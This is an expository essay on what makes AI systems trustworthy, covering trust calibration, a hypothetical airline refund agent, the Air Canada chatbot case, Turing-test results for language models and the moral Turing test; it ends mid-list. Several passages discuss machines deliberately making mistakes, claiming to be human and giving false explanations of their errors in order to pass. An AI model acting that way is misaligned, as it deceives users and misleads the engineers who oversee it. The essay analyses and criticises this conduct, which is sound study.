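# Mentoring, Monitoring and Testing: What Makes an AI System Trustworthy

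## What does it mean to trust a machine, and what counts as evidence?

Researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence examine when people rely on AI systems and whether they have good reason to. They draw on engineering, psychology and research on trust between people. Their work matters most where a system's mistake can lose money or kill people.

An AI system is trustworthy when it does what people rely on it to do, under stated conditions, and fails in ways they can tolerate. Builders and buyers can make a system trustworthy, or check that it is, by testing its behaviour repeatedly before putting it to work, having it run checks on itself, watching it in use, giving it a safe behaviour to fall back on, or having it learn from and defer to a human mentor. In the Turing test, the best-known test of a machine, a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell the machine from a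 human, so the test measures imitation rather than trustworthiness.

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for people who test military systems, cites a count of more than 100 definitions of trust in technology, and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Distinguishing between trust, trustworthiness and reliability removes much of the confusion this causes.

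### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on people's attitudes toward it.

Reliability is narrower than trustworthiness. It is how consistently a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions, usually expressed as a rate. In conventional software, a single wrong result points to a bug. A program that sorts numbers, for example, has only one right answer. AI systems need a looser standard. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* that testers measure an AI system's accuracy by the proportion of its decisions that are correct,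 without requiring every one to be. A reliable AI system therefore still makes some mistakes, and whether it is trustworthy also depends on which mistakes it makes and how much harm they do.

People can trust a system that performs badly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, participants first met a robot in an ordinary task and then, amid artificial smoke and fire alarms, chose whether to follow its directions. All 26 followed it, although half had seen the same robot guide people poorly minutes earlier. People can also reject a capable system. Lee and See, citing Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 work, mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit. This evidence is weaker because Lee and See give no failure rate to show how reliable the controllers were.

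Both cases concern what people did, and behaviour is only a rough guide to attitude. Lee and See call the behaviour reliance and treat trust as one influence on it, alongside others such as workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill. Someone who smells smoke may follow a robot they doubt. Engineers sometimes define trust differently. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define it as accepted dependence, even if the acceptance is unthinking or unwilling, as when there is no alternative. A passenger with no other way to claim a refund therefore trusts the airline's chat window by their definition, but only relies on it by Lee and See's.

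### Calibrated and warranted trust

If trust and trustworthiness can come apart, the sensible aim is to match them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level corresponds to what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse, meaning that people rely on it where they should not. Distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. (Calibration also has a second meaning, agreement between the confidence a system states and its actual rate of success.)

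Besides being at the right overall level, trust needs resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and specificity, so that trust varies with the function and the moment. Suppose a refund system is nearly perfect on cancelled flights but very unreliable on group bookings. A clerk who trusts it "about 90 per cent" on every claim has poor functional specificity, and may check the wrong cases even if 90 per cent is the correct average.

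*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) states explicitly that calibrating trust well improves how people use a system but does not change the system itself. Not all parties want well-calibrated trust. Razin and Alexander observe that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should assess trust and trustworthiness separately and on evidence.

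Trust can also match the system's quality by luck. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, because a company with a large budget may build both, but this user would be just as confident if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. The trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model performs well.

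Jacovi and colleagues describe an experiment based on this definition, in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the system really is, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The evacuation study comes close to this design because some participants had seen poor guidance. They followed at the same rate as the others, so by this measure little of the reliance was warranted. But because everybody followed, the rates could not show a difference in attitude, and the smoke and alarms may have kept any such difference from affecting behavior.

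### Trust in a particular contract

People rarely trust anything without limit; they trust a pharmacist to fill a prescription, but not to repair their car. Jacovi and colleagues define trust in an AI system in a similarly limited way, as the belief that it will keep a particular contract, meaning an explicit or implicit agreement about its behaviour, while accepting the risk that it will not. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. The contract includes the context in which the system is used, because a medical model may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others, even when the task looks the same.

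The record of the Patriot, an American missile defence system, shows why the contract needs to be explicit. Razin and Alexander recount that in the Iraq war of 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. Its operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system. The nine interceptions are evidence that the Patriot can hit missiles, but almost no evidence that it will spare friendly aircraft. Earlier testing on this second contract was thin: a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features absent from the tests.

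No real system keeps its contract every time, however precise the contract is. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it can avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so someone has to decide what is acceptable. The claim that a system is trustworthy is therefore incomplete until someone names the task, the operating conditions (the range of inputs, users and surroundings for which the claim holds) and the failures people can tolerate.

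One objection to the contractual account of trust is that ordinary users don't draw up contracts. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) adopts the account but concedes that it may be over-simplified and misses much of how trust works in human societies. This is a fair criticism of the account as psychology, but it matters less when the account is used to decide what counts as evidence. A tester has to know what to test for, and a dispute over a broken expectation soon forces someone to say what the expectation was.

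### An agent that handles airline refunds

A Canadian tribunal heard such a dispute over an airline's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, and the airline refused the refund.

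In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the airline's chatbot, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The implicit contract was that answers on the airline's site state the airline's rules. The case shows that the chatbot broke this contract once, but a claim about its reliability would require evidence of how often it was wrong.

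Suppose an airline goes further and installs an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The agent reads a customer's refund request, looks up the booking and the fare rules, and pays the refund if the rules allow it. If they do not, it refuses and gives the correct reason. If the rules leave the case open, it passes the request to a clerk. Its operating conditions are written requests in English about tickets bought directly from the airline, under the current fare rules.

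Three things that could go wrong differ greatly in cost:

- The agent asks for a death certificate that the customer has already sent. The customer loses a few minutes.
- The agent pays $400 to someone whom the rules do not entitle to it. The airline loses the money, though it may recover some.
- The agent cancels a valid onward ticket while handling a question about a seat fee, and the passenger finds out at the airport, abroad.

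Avižienis and colleagues rank failures in this way, from minor ones, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude larger. Each level normally has its own maximum acceptable probability. Suppose the airline sets a target for the $400 mistake, an improper refund, of at most one in 10,000 requests. At 2,000 requests a day, that allows about one every five days.

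An agent that refused every customer would meet the target, so the airline needs a separate limit on wrongful refusals and a far lower one on wrongful cancellations. Whether an agent meets the target also depends on operating conditions, such as the share of requests that are invalid. If nine in ten requests come from people with a valid claim, only 1,000 of every 10,000 could lead to an improper refund, and the agent may get one of those wrong. If word spreads that the agent is generous and half of all requests become invalid, the same agent, with the same error rate on invalid requests, makes five improper refunds in 10,000.

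### Fault, error and failure

To say where a check could have stopped a bad refund, we need names for the stages leading to it. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose the airline changes a fare rule in March and nobody updates the agent's copy. The outdated copy is the fault, and it lies dormant, perhaps for weeks, until a customer with that type of ticket writes in. The agent then marks the ticket as refundable, which is an error, but no one has lost anything yet. The failure occurs when the airline pays the refund. A program that checks each payment against the current rules could block this one and prevent the failure. Otherwise, the agent's failure becomes a fault for the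 next system, such as the airline's accounts.

Customers and courts mostly see failures, but repairing a system requires finding the faults that cause them. In the Air Canada case, the failure is on record word for word, but the fault is unknown because the airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. Under this scheme, the fault can also lie in the specification, if it doesn't adequately describe what the system is for. An agent that follows an incomplete set of refund rules exactly may therefore still fail the customer.

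### What counts as evidence

Evidence about trustworthiness comes either from how a system reaches its decisions or from what it does. Jacovi and colleagues compare relying on a system's reasoning to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies, and relying on its behavior to trusting one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Explanations of a system's reasoning help only if they describe that reasoning accurately and the user knows what good reasoning on the task looks like. They can also mislead users. Razin and Alexander cite research in which the appearance of transparency alone raised users' trust.

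*Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with the system as a black box is both. It proposes that people score each contract by estimating, from the system's behaviour, how likely the system is to keep it. They then use the scores and the consequences of failure to decide how closely humans should stay involved. This suits the refund agent well, because the airline cares what the agent pays out and can count it. But interaction is sufficient only if the system's future behaviour resembles the behaviour people have observed, as the Patriot's operators learned.

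Jacovi and colleagues identify three main sources of behavioural evidence: an expert's opinion, data from real use, and test sets, which are collections of cases with known right answers. Real use gives the most realistic cases, but nobody controls which ones turn up. A test set can concentrate on a single contract, for instance with 5,000 invalid refund requests, but it then looks unlike an ordinary week of requests. Both kinds of evidence are reliable only if the recorded answers are right, the cases are representative, and conditions don't change much between the test and the use, as they might if an airline changed its fare rules. The score must also measure whether the agent keeps the contract. Customers' ratings would be a poor measure, because an agent that paid every refund request would be rated too highly.

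### When each method acts

The methods for making a system trustworthy, or finding out whether it is, differ in when they act and in what they yield.

| Method | When it acts | What it yields | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | Before launch, and whenever the agent asks | Better behaviour, and help with hard cases | A clerk shows it how to treat bereavement claims and decides the ones it passes on |
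| Testing | Before launch, and again after changes | Evidence of how often it fails | Staff run thousands of past and invented requests and count improper refunds |
| Monitoring | During use | Evidence from real requests, and a chance to intervene | A program holds unusual payments until a clerk has looked at them |
| Fail-safe defaults | When a check fails or permission is missing | A limit on the harm | The agent pays nothing, leaves the booking alone and calls a clerk |

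A self-test, which a system runs on its own parts or outputs, can take place before launch or on every request.

Improving a system is different from knowing how good it is. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between preventing and tolerating faults, which make a system able to deliver dependable service, and removing faults and forecasting their consequences, which give people grounds for confidence in that ability. A mentor may greatly improve the refund agent without the airline learning how often it fails. Testing may measure the failure rate precisely, but the agent will keep making the same mistakes until somebody fixes what the tests found.

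Even all four methods together can fail, because one cause can defeat several checks at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the mentor, the test answers and the monitoring program all take their rules from the same outdated page, the agent will learn the wrong rule, pass its tests and pay the wrong refunds without raising an alarm. The fail-safe default won't take effect, because no check will have failed.

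## Does passing the Turing test show that a machine can be relied on?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who devised the test, meant it to replace the question "Can machines think?" Stacewicz and Sołoducha point out in *The Turing Test and the Issue of Trust in AI Systems* (2024) that he did not explicitly discuss trust. But people often judge strangers by talking to them, so it is natural to treat passing the test as some reason to rely on a machine.

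### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

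This criterion compares two error rates and sets no pass mark. In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) describes how many readers turned this prediction into a rule that a computer passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges in five minutes.

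In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and replies 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not remark on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away. A pocket calculator would fail the test immediately, although it is among the most reliable machines.

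Turing also lets the witnesses boast as much as they like, while the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". He wanted a judge who was not an expert on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) attributes this to his wish to challenge critics who were sure of human superiority, for which an ordinary person's verdict would be enough. An airline checking its refund agent would instead watch the agent process requests and hire someone who knew how such agents go wrong.

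### Language models that pass

Programmers tried for decades to build a machine that could pass the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; first version 2025) report that three language models (systems trained on large amounts of writing to generate text) have passed. In each game, a judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid workers from Prolific, an online recruitment service. They took turns as the judge and the person being questioned, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

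The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B one of two sets of written instructions, or prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave some background information. The longer prompt added the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, judges also talked to the older GPT-4o, which had the short prompt, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

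| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A rate of 50 per cent means that judges did no better than tossing a coin. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its rate is not significantly below that, so both models pass with the persona. Bored judges clicking at random would also produce 50 per cent, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Judges usually recognised it as a machine, which shows they were paying at least some attention. If a machine passed whenever judges identified the human in no more than 70 per cent of games, both models would pass even without the persona, since the figures were 64 per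 cent against GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent against LLaMa. Among the students alone, they were 72 and 74 per cent, so both models would have failed.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 online workers, 396 games and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. In the five-minute games with online workers, LLaMa had scored 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent. The extra time may have helped judges a little, although different people took part. Both language models still scored above 50 per cent.

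Later studies of other models are much smaller. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model from OpenAI passed a three-party test, held in Finnish in May 2026, for which 66 people registered. Judges put each question to both witnesses and had to ask at least three before giving a final verdict. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone was both judge and witness, and found that people are still sometimes mistaken about who is a machine. The largest samples come from an easier test, in which a player chats with a single partner for two minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) cites one such game with over 1.5 million players, who identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent when the partner was a bot.

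### What the judges were looking for

Jones and Bergen classified what judges asked and the reasons they gave for their decisions. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most common reasons concerned linguistic style (27 per cent) and how the conversation flowed (23 per cent), and many judges reported a gut feeling.

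Some of the judges' most accurate verdicts came when they picked a witness as human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly says that the models succeeded by making mistakes like a human would, and that displaying knowledge did not help them.

Paul Marks reported in Communications of the ACM that several speakers at a London meeting for the test's 75th anniversary wanted to retire it because people are so easy to fool. ELIZA's 23 per cent gives them some support. But Jones and Bergen found from the transcripts that many judges had chosen ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. These judges' idea of what machines are like was out of date or wrong. A machine in the three-party game also has to seem more human than a real person answering in the next window,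 not just seem human to a credulous judge.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. This would explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people, and it means that results may change as people's expectations change. A judge's idea of a human could include dependability, but hardly any judges in these games asked questions that would reveal it.

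### From talking like a human to being reliable

Someone who wants to rely on a machine because it passed needs an argument roughly like this:

1. The machine talks like a human.
2. Humans are reliable enough for the work.
3. Whatever talks like a human will also do the work like a human.

The conclusion, that the machine is reliable enough for the work, does follow if all of these are true.

Language models talk like humans, within limits. The evidence covers chats of up to 15 minutes, with messages of at most 300 characters and judges who were not chosen for any expertise. The results also depend heavily on the persona the model is given. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time with the persona and 36 per cent without it. This is a bigger problem for the airline than the time limit. The airline doesn't want a refund agent that writes slang and plays dumb, so it would write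 its own prompt, and the system it installed would not be the one that passed.

Human reliability depends on the person and the work. Turing observed that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine does. The human witnesses in the experiments were students and online workers, and nobody checked whether they could apply a fare rule. If a machine matches them in conversation, that gives an airline no reason to expect it to keep improper refunds below one in 10,000 requests, a standard the airline's own clerks may not meet either.

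Clerks are also reliable partly because the airline selects and trains them, caps what they may pay out and has a supervisor look at odd cases. Talking like a clerk does not give a machine any of this. Its mistakes may also spread more widely. A clerk who misremembers a rule affects the requests on one desk, whereas an agent with an outdated rule can misapply it to every matching request the airline receives.

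The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a machine that talks well will also work well. This inference has some merit for people. An applicant who explains the fare rules well has probably learned them by using them, and will bring the same memory and the same wish to keep the job to the work itself. Nothing guarantees such a connection in a language model. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, but it would be very strange if instructions to be shy and use slang had also made it better at deciding refunds. If a prompt can double the score without improving the model's work, the score is a poor guide to how well the model will do the job.

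The game also doesn't test most of what a refund agent does. Witnesses only send messages, but the agent looks up bookings, cancels tickets and moves money. The agent might describe the bereavement policy perfectly and then pay the wrong passenger. Even a system that only talks can sound right and still be wrong. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a clear and plausible answer that contradicted the page it linked to.

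Passing is direct evidence of reliability only for work that consists of seeming human for a few minutes. A company that sells practice conversations to trainee negotiators might want this. On the view that trustworthiness is always relative to a particular contract, GPT-4.5 with its persona kept the contract "pass for a person in a five-minute chat" in 73 per cent of games. The airline has no use for that contract, and adopting it would do its customers a disservice.

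### Imitation and candour

Passing the Turing test has little to do with reliability, and Stacewicz and Sołoducha argue that it even conflicts with something people need from a reliable system, which is honest answers that reflect what the machine can really do. A machine that is faster or more precise than a human must hide this to pass, by giving slow, incomplete or wrong answers. They see an irreducible contradiction between answering the judge honestly and giving answers that nobody can tell from a human's.

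To pass, a machine must also explain itself as the judge would expect a person to, whatever actually produced its answer. If the refund agent wrongly pays a claim because its copy of the rules is out of date, it might say, "Sorry, I misread the date." That sounds human, but it would send the airline's engineers looking for the wrong fault. Turing wrote that in a machine programmed to make deliberate mistakes, a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake. A judge who sees a wrong sum therefore can't easily tell whether the machine made the mistake on purpose or is malfunctioning.

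Stacewicz and Sołoducha also make the psychological claim that a machine which pretends to be human and hides its abilities certainly cannot inspire trust. This seems too strong, because a judge who has taken the machine for a person doesn't know it is pretending and may trust it a good deal. The objection works better as a point about trustworthiness. A high score is evidence that the system can keep up a false impression, which gives the airline no reason to rely on it to report its own errors.

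Perhaps the airline should not hold this too strongly against a particular model. The researchers had told the models to play what Jones, in UC San Diego's article, calls "a game about lying for the models", and a system that follows instructions to play a part may also follow instructions to be candid. But the game gives no credit for candour. Judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent of games. A machine that always answered this truthfully would have given itself away each time, so a developer who trained a system to score well would be training it not to answer honestly.

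*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that Turing never encouraged cheap deception. According to the paper, a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. It should learn through a general process of teaching, which Turing expected to produce human fallibility naturally, without special coaching. GPT-4.5's persona looks like such coaching, and if it is, the 73 per cent would not count. Jones and Bergen defend the prompt by arguing that every AI system needs some instructions, and that without them a language model would fail trivially, for instance by identifying itself as an AI.

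Turing's text gives some support to each side, since he also wrote of a machine "programmed for playing the game" that gets its sums wrong on purpose. The dispute matters less for reliability than it seems, because a machine that picks up human fallibility through learning still gives wrong answers, even if they are not deceptive.

### Miss Parker's doctors

A different objection begins with how people come to trust one another. In *What Use Is a Turing Chatterbox?* (Communications of the ACM, 2000), Ronald and Sipper set aside whether passing shows intelligence and ask what a machine that passes would be good for. They imagine a Miss Parker who wakes up ill. In one version, friends recommend a Dr Jekyll. The gold lettering on his door, a kindly nurse who says he is the best there is, and his silver hair and white coat all put her at ease. In another version, city hall sends her to a clinic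 where a box scans her in silence and prints out a diagnosis. She feels uneasy, even though the box may be just as intelligent as the doctor.

Ronald and Sipper attribute the difference to "signposts" that people collect about one another over years from friends, colleagues, newspapers and institutions. They remark that there might be a five-minute test of intelligence, but that few people would rely on a five-minute test of trust.

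Their signposts vary in quality, though. The friends' recommendations are some evidence of how Dr Jekyll has treated patients, but the white coat and silver hair are almost none. Trusting a doctor because of them is as unwarranted as trusting a model because of its polished interface. Miss Parker might well feel at ease even if Dr Jekyll were a bad doctor. So the essay explains why people trust doctors more convincingly than it shows that they are right to. It does show that a conversation doesn't provide a track record or credentials that someone else has checked.

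In a third version, Miss Parker consults a machine on her screen that looks like a man in his fifties and tells her it is a machine. The next day she feels worse and calls again. This time a chimpanzee with a stethoscope appears and assures her that it is the same Dr Jekyll. A track record is useful only if it belongs to the system that will do the work. A person keeps one mind in one body, but software can change while keeping its name, or stay the same under a new one. Jones and Bergen met this problem when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 between their experiments. They could no longer test the model that had scored 73 per cent, and GPT-5 needed a new measurement.

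Finally, Ronald and Sipper ask who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. They expect people to hold manufacturers responsible at first, but doubt that this will be enough as machines grow more autonomous. In Moffatt's case the tribunal held the airline responsible, so someone can be accountable for a machine's mistakes even if the machine is not. Accountability gives a company a reason to keep its system reliable and gives customers some redress when it isn't. A judge in a Turing test could not learn from the conversation whether anyone is accountable for the machine.

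### What passing is evidence for

Philosophers have defended the test in ways that these objections don't address. In "An Analysis of the Turing Test" (1976), James Moor argued that passing provides inductive evidence of thinking, similar to the evidence people have about each other, and need not be treated as the definition of thinking. Someone who has talked at length with a machine may reasonably infer that it thinks, and may withdraw the inference after learning more about how it works.

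Induction of this kind has a simple form. After a pass, the odds that a hypothesis is true are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of a pass if it is false)

GPT-4.5 with its persona wins 73 per cent of games, and ELIZA wins 23 per cent. If the hidden machine must be one of the two, a single win multiplies the odds that it is GPT-4.5 by about three. The game is therefore decent evidence about conversational ability, and repeating it strengthens that evidence.

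Suppose the airline has two refund agents with the same language model and persona, but one works from the current fare rules and the other from last year's. They converse equally well and pass the test equally often, so the likelihood ratio is one and a pass doesn't change the odds that an agent is reliable. Moor's defence is sound for hypotheses that affect how a machine converses, but a refund agent's reliability may hardly affect its conversation.

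Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, gave the test a more technical defence in "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007). In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover unpredictable questions, and the answers establish a claim with only a small chance of error. Shieber was answering an objection by the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981, Block had imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine would pass the test by looking up replies, without having any intelligence.

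Shieber replies that the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a judge could sensibly send any of 1,000 messages at each turn. After four turns there are 1,000⁴, or a trillion, possible sequences of messages, and a large computer could store a reply to each. After 11 turns there are 10³³, far too many for any computer to store replies to. If judges sent half the messages in Jones and Bergen's experiments, they had about four turns in the typical five-minute conversation and 11 in the typical 15-minute one. A machine that keeps answering sensibly for long enough must therefore be working out its replies somehow, rather than following a memorised script.

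Turing had a similar idea when he compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and whether a winter's day would do as well. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and asks whether the Dickens character Mr Pickwick would mind the comparison. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a student can't prepare for all of them.

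The judges in the experiments were not very good examiners. They chose small talk, the most predictable material they could have used, and ELIZA still won about a fifth of its games, even though it has only a few rules and no memorised conversations. Judges who err that often need to play many games, or ask better questions, before the result comes close to a proof.

Suppose a skilled examiner with plenty of time asks the refund agent why it would refuse a certain claim, what would change if the passenger had died before the ticket was issued, and which rule wins when two conflict. If the agent gets everything right, she has shown that it can apply the fare rules to new cases, and an agent could hardly be reliable without that ability. But it may still misapply the rules in one of every 50 real requests, when the booking record is incomplete, the customer is lying, or the agent has to issue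 the refund itself. To find out, the airline has to check how the agent handles real requests and count its errors.

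## Can the Turing test be changed into a test of trustworthiness?

Several philosophers have tried to keep the form of Turing's test while changing what the judge looks for. The best-known variant replaces small talk with questions about morality.

### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed this variant in "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000). The judge questions a person and a machine only about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. This topic is better because the answers can at least be relevant to the machine's job. For example, a judge might ask the refund agent what it would do for a grieving customer who missed a deadline by one day.

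But as in the original game, the machine can fail by being better than a person. If most clerks admit that they would bend a rule for a friend, the judge can identify the machine by its promise to treat everyone alike. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether the machine or the person acts less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the person, so acting more morally than a person no longer makes it fail.

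However, a good overall result can hide a rare but serious error. Suppose judges compare 100 of the agent's decisions with 100 of a clerk's. They prefer the agent's in 60 cases and see no difference in 39. In the remaining case, the agent wrongly cancels a sick passenger's ticket home. The agent passes easily, although no airline would accept one such cancellation in every 100 decisions.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the moral Turing test, like Turing's, covers only talk, not morally significant actions. An airline could meet this objection by giving judges records of what the agent and the clerks did. But the main experiments with the test have compared words.

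### What judges made of a machine's moral judgements

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They used ten scenarios, half about harm, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and half about breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course wrote a few sentences on why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters selected the best answers. GPT-4 had one attempt at each scenario.

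A sample of US adults, 286 of whom were included in the analysis, then read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them. For each pair, they chose the answer they thought was more intelligent, more trustworthy and so on, or said they had no preference. They favoured GPT-4 on seven of ten measures, including trustworthiness and virtue, and showed no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. Only seven people guessed that a machine had written some answers.

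GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but not by a wide margin on every measure. On trustworthiness, participants chose GPT-4 in an average of only 1.5 more pairs than they chose the student, so on average they preferred GPT-4 in at most about six of the ten pairs.

The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and asked them to identify it. Averaged over the ten scenarios, 71 per cent of the choices were right, so GPT-4 failed the original moral test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped participants recognise them. Participants also mentioned word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

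A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) report a similar result when the comparison is with an expert, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that undergraduates are easy to beat.

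A later experiment also measured whether people agreed with the answers. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 dilemmas and everyday choices from 30 people and two models of the older GPT-3.5 family. New participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct guess, guessed correctly whether a person or a model had written an answer 64 per cent of the time with one model and 71 per cent with the other. In dilemmas that required doing harm in person, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with people's, though the difference was clear for only one of the models. On choices with no moral stakes, they agreed more with people's answers.

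Participants also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves while reading, so some may have liked an answer first and then assumed that a person wrote it.

In both experiments people reacted to a few sentences of text, and the trustworthiness ratings in the first actually measure trust. Nobody checked whether the models would give the same judgement twice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to such questions are highly sensitive to trivial changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". If the refund agent's decision on a claim depends on the options' labels, customers can't rely on the agent, however well it argues for its answer.

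### Verification instead of a verdict

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system. They prefer verification, in which engineers write the system's norms into it explicitly, design it so that others can inspect how it makes decisions, and check that its reasoning leads to the right behaviour.

Suppose two agents refuse the same invalid claim. One applies the rule against requests made after travel, while the other has picked up a tendency to refuse letters with spelling mistakes. A judge who sees only the refusals will rate the agents equally, but an engineer who can inspect how each decision was made can see that the second agent is likely to refuse valid claims with spelling mistakes too.

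Defenders of the moral Turing test can reply that people also judge one another by behaviour. An airline, for example, does not inspect its clerks' brains. *The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) argues that a machine that passes the test acts morally, though one that fails may do so too. Passing would not be enough to show reliability, however, because both agents in the example could pass.

A more practical reply is that engineers can't yet verify a language model in this way. Stacewicz and Sołoducha note that a decision tree is easy to explain because it follows explicit branching rules, whereas explaining a neural network takes sophisticated algorithms whose reliability is still disputed. Language models are neural networks, so an airline that insisted on full verification could not use them, even if one made fewer mistakes than its clerks.

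This reply seems right, but it is a better argument for testing behaviour in general than for the moral Turing test. The airline can check thousands of the agent's decisions against the fare rules without asking anyone which agent seems more moral. It can also have a language model extract the facts from the customer's letter and an ordinary program with written rules decide whether to pay. Engineers can verify the program, but they still have to test the model's reading, because the program will apply the right rule to the wrong date if the model misreads the letter.

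### Four conditions for a test of trust

Stacewicz and Sołoducha propose a compromise. They keep Turing's idea of questioning the machine, but set four conditions for a good test of trustworthy AI, and argue that the moral Turing test doesn't meet them either:

- The test should check whether the machine can explain its decisions.
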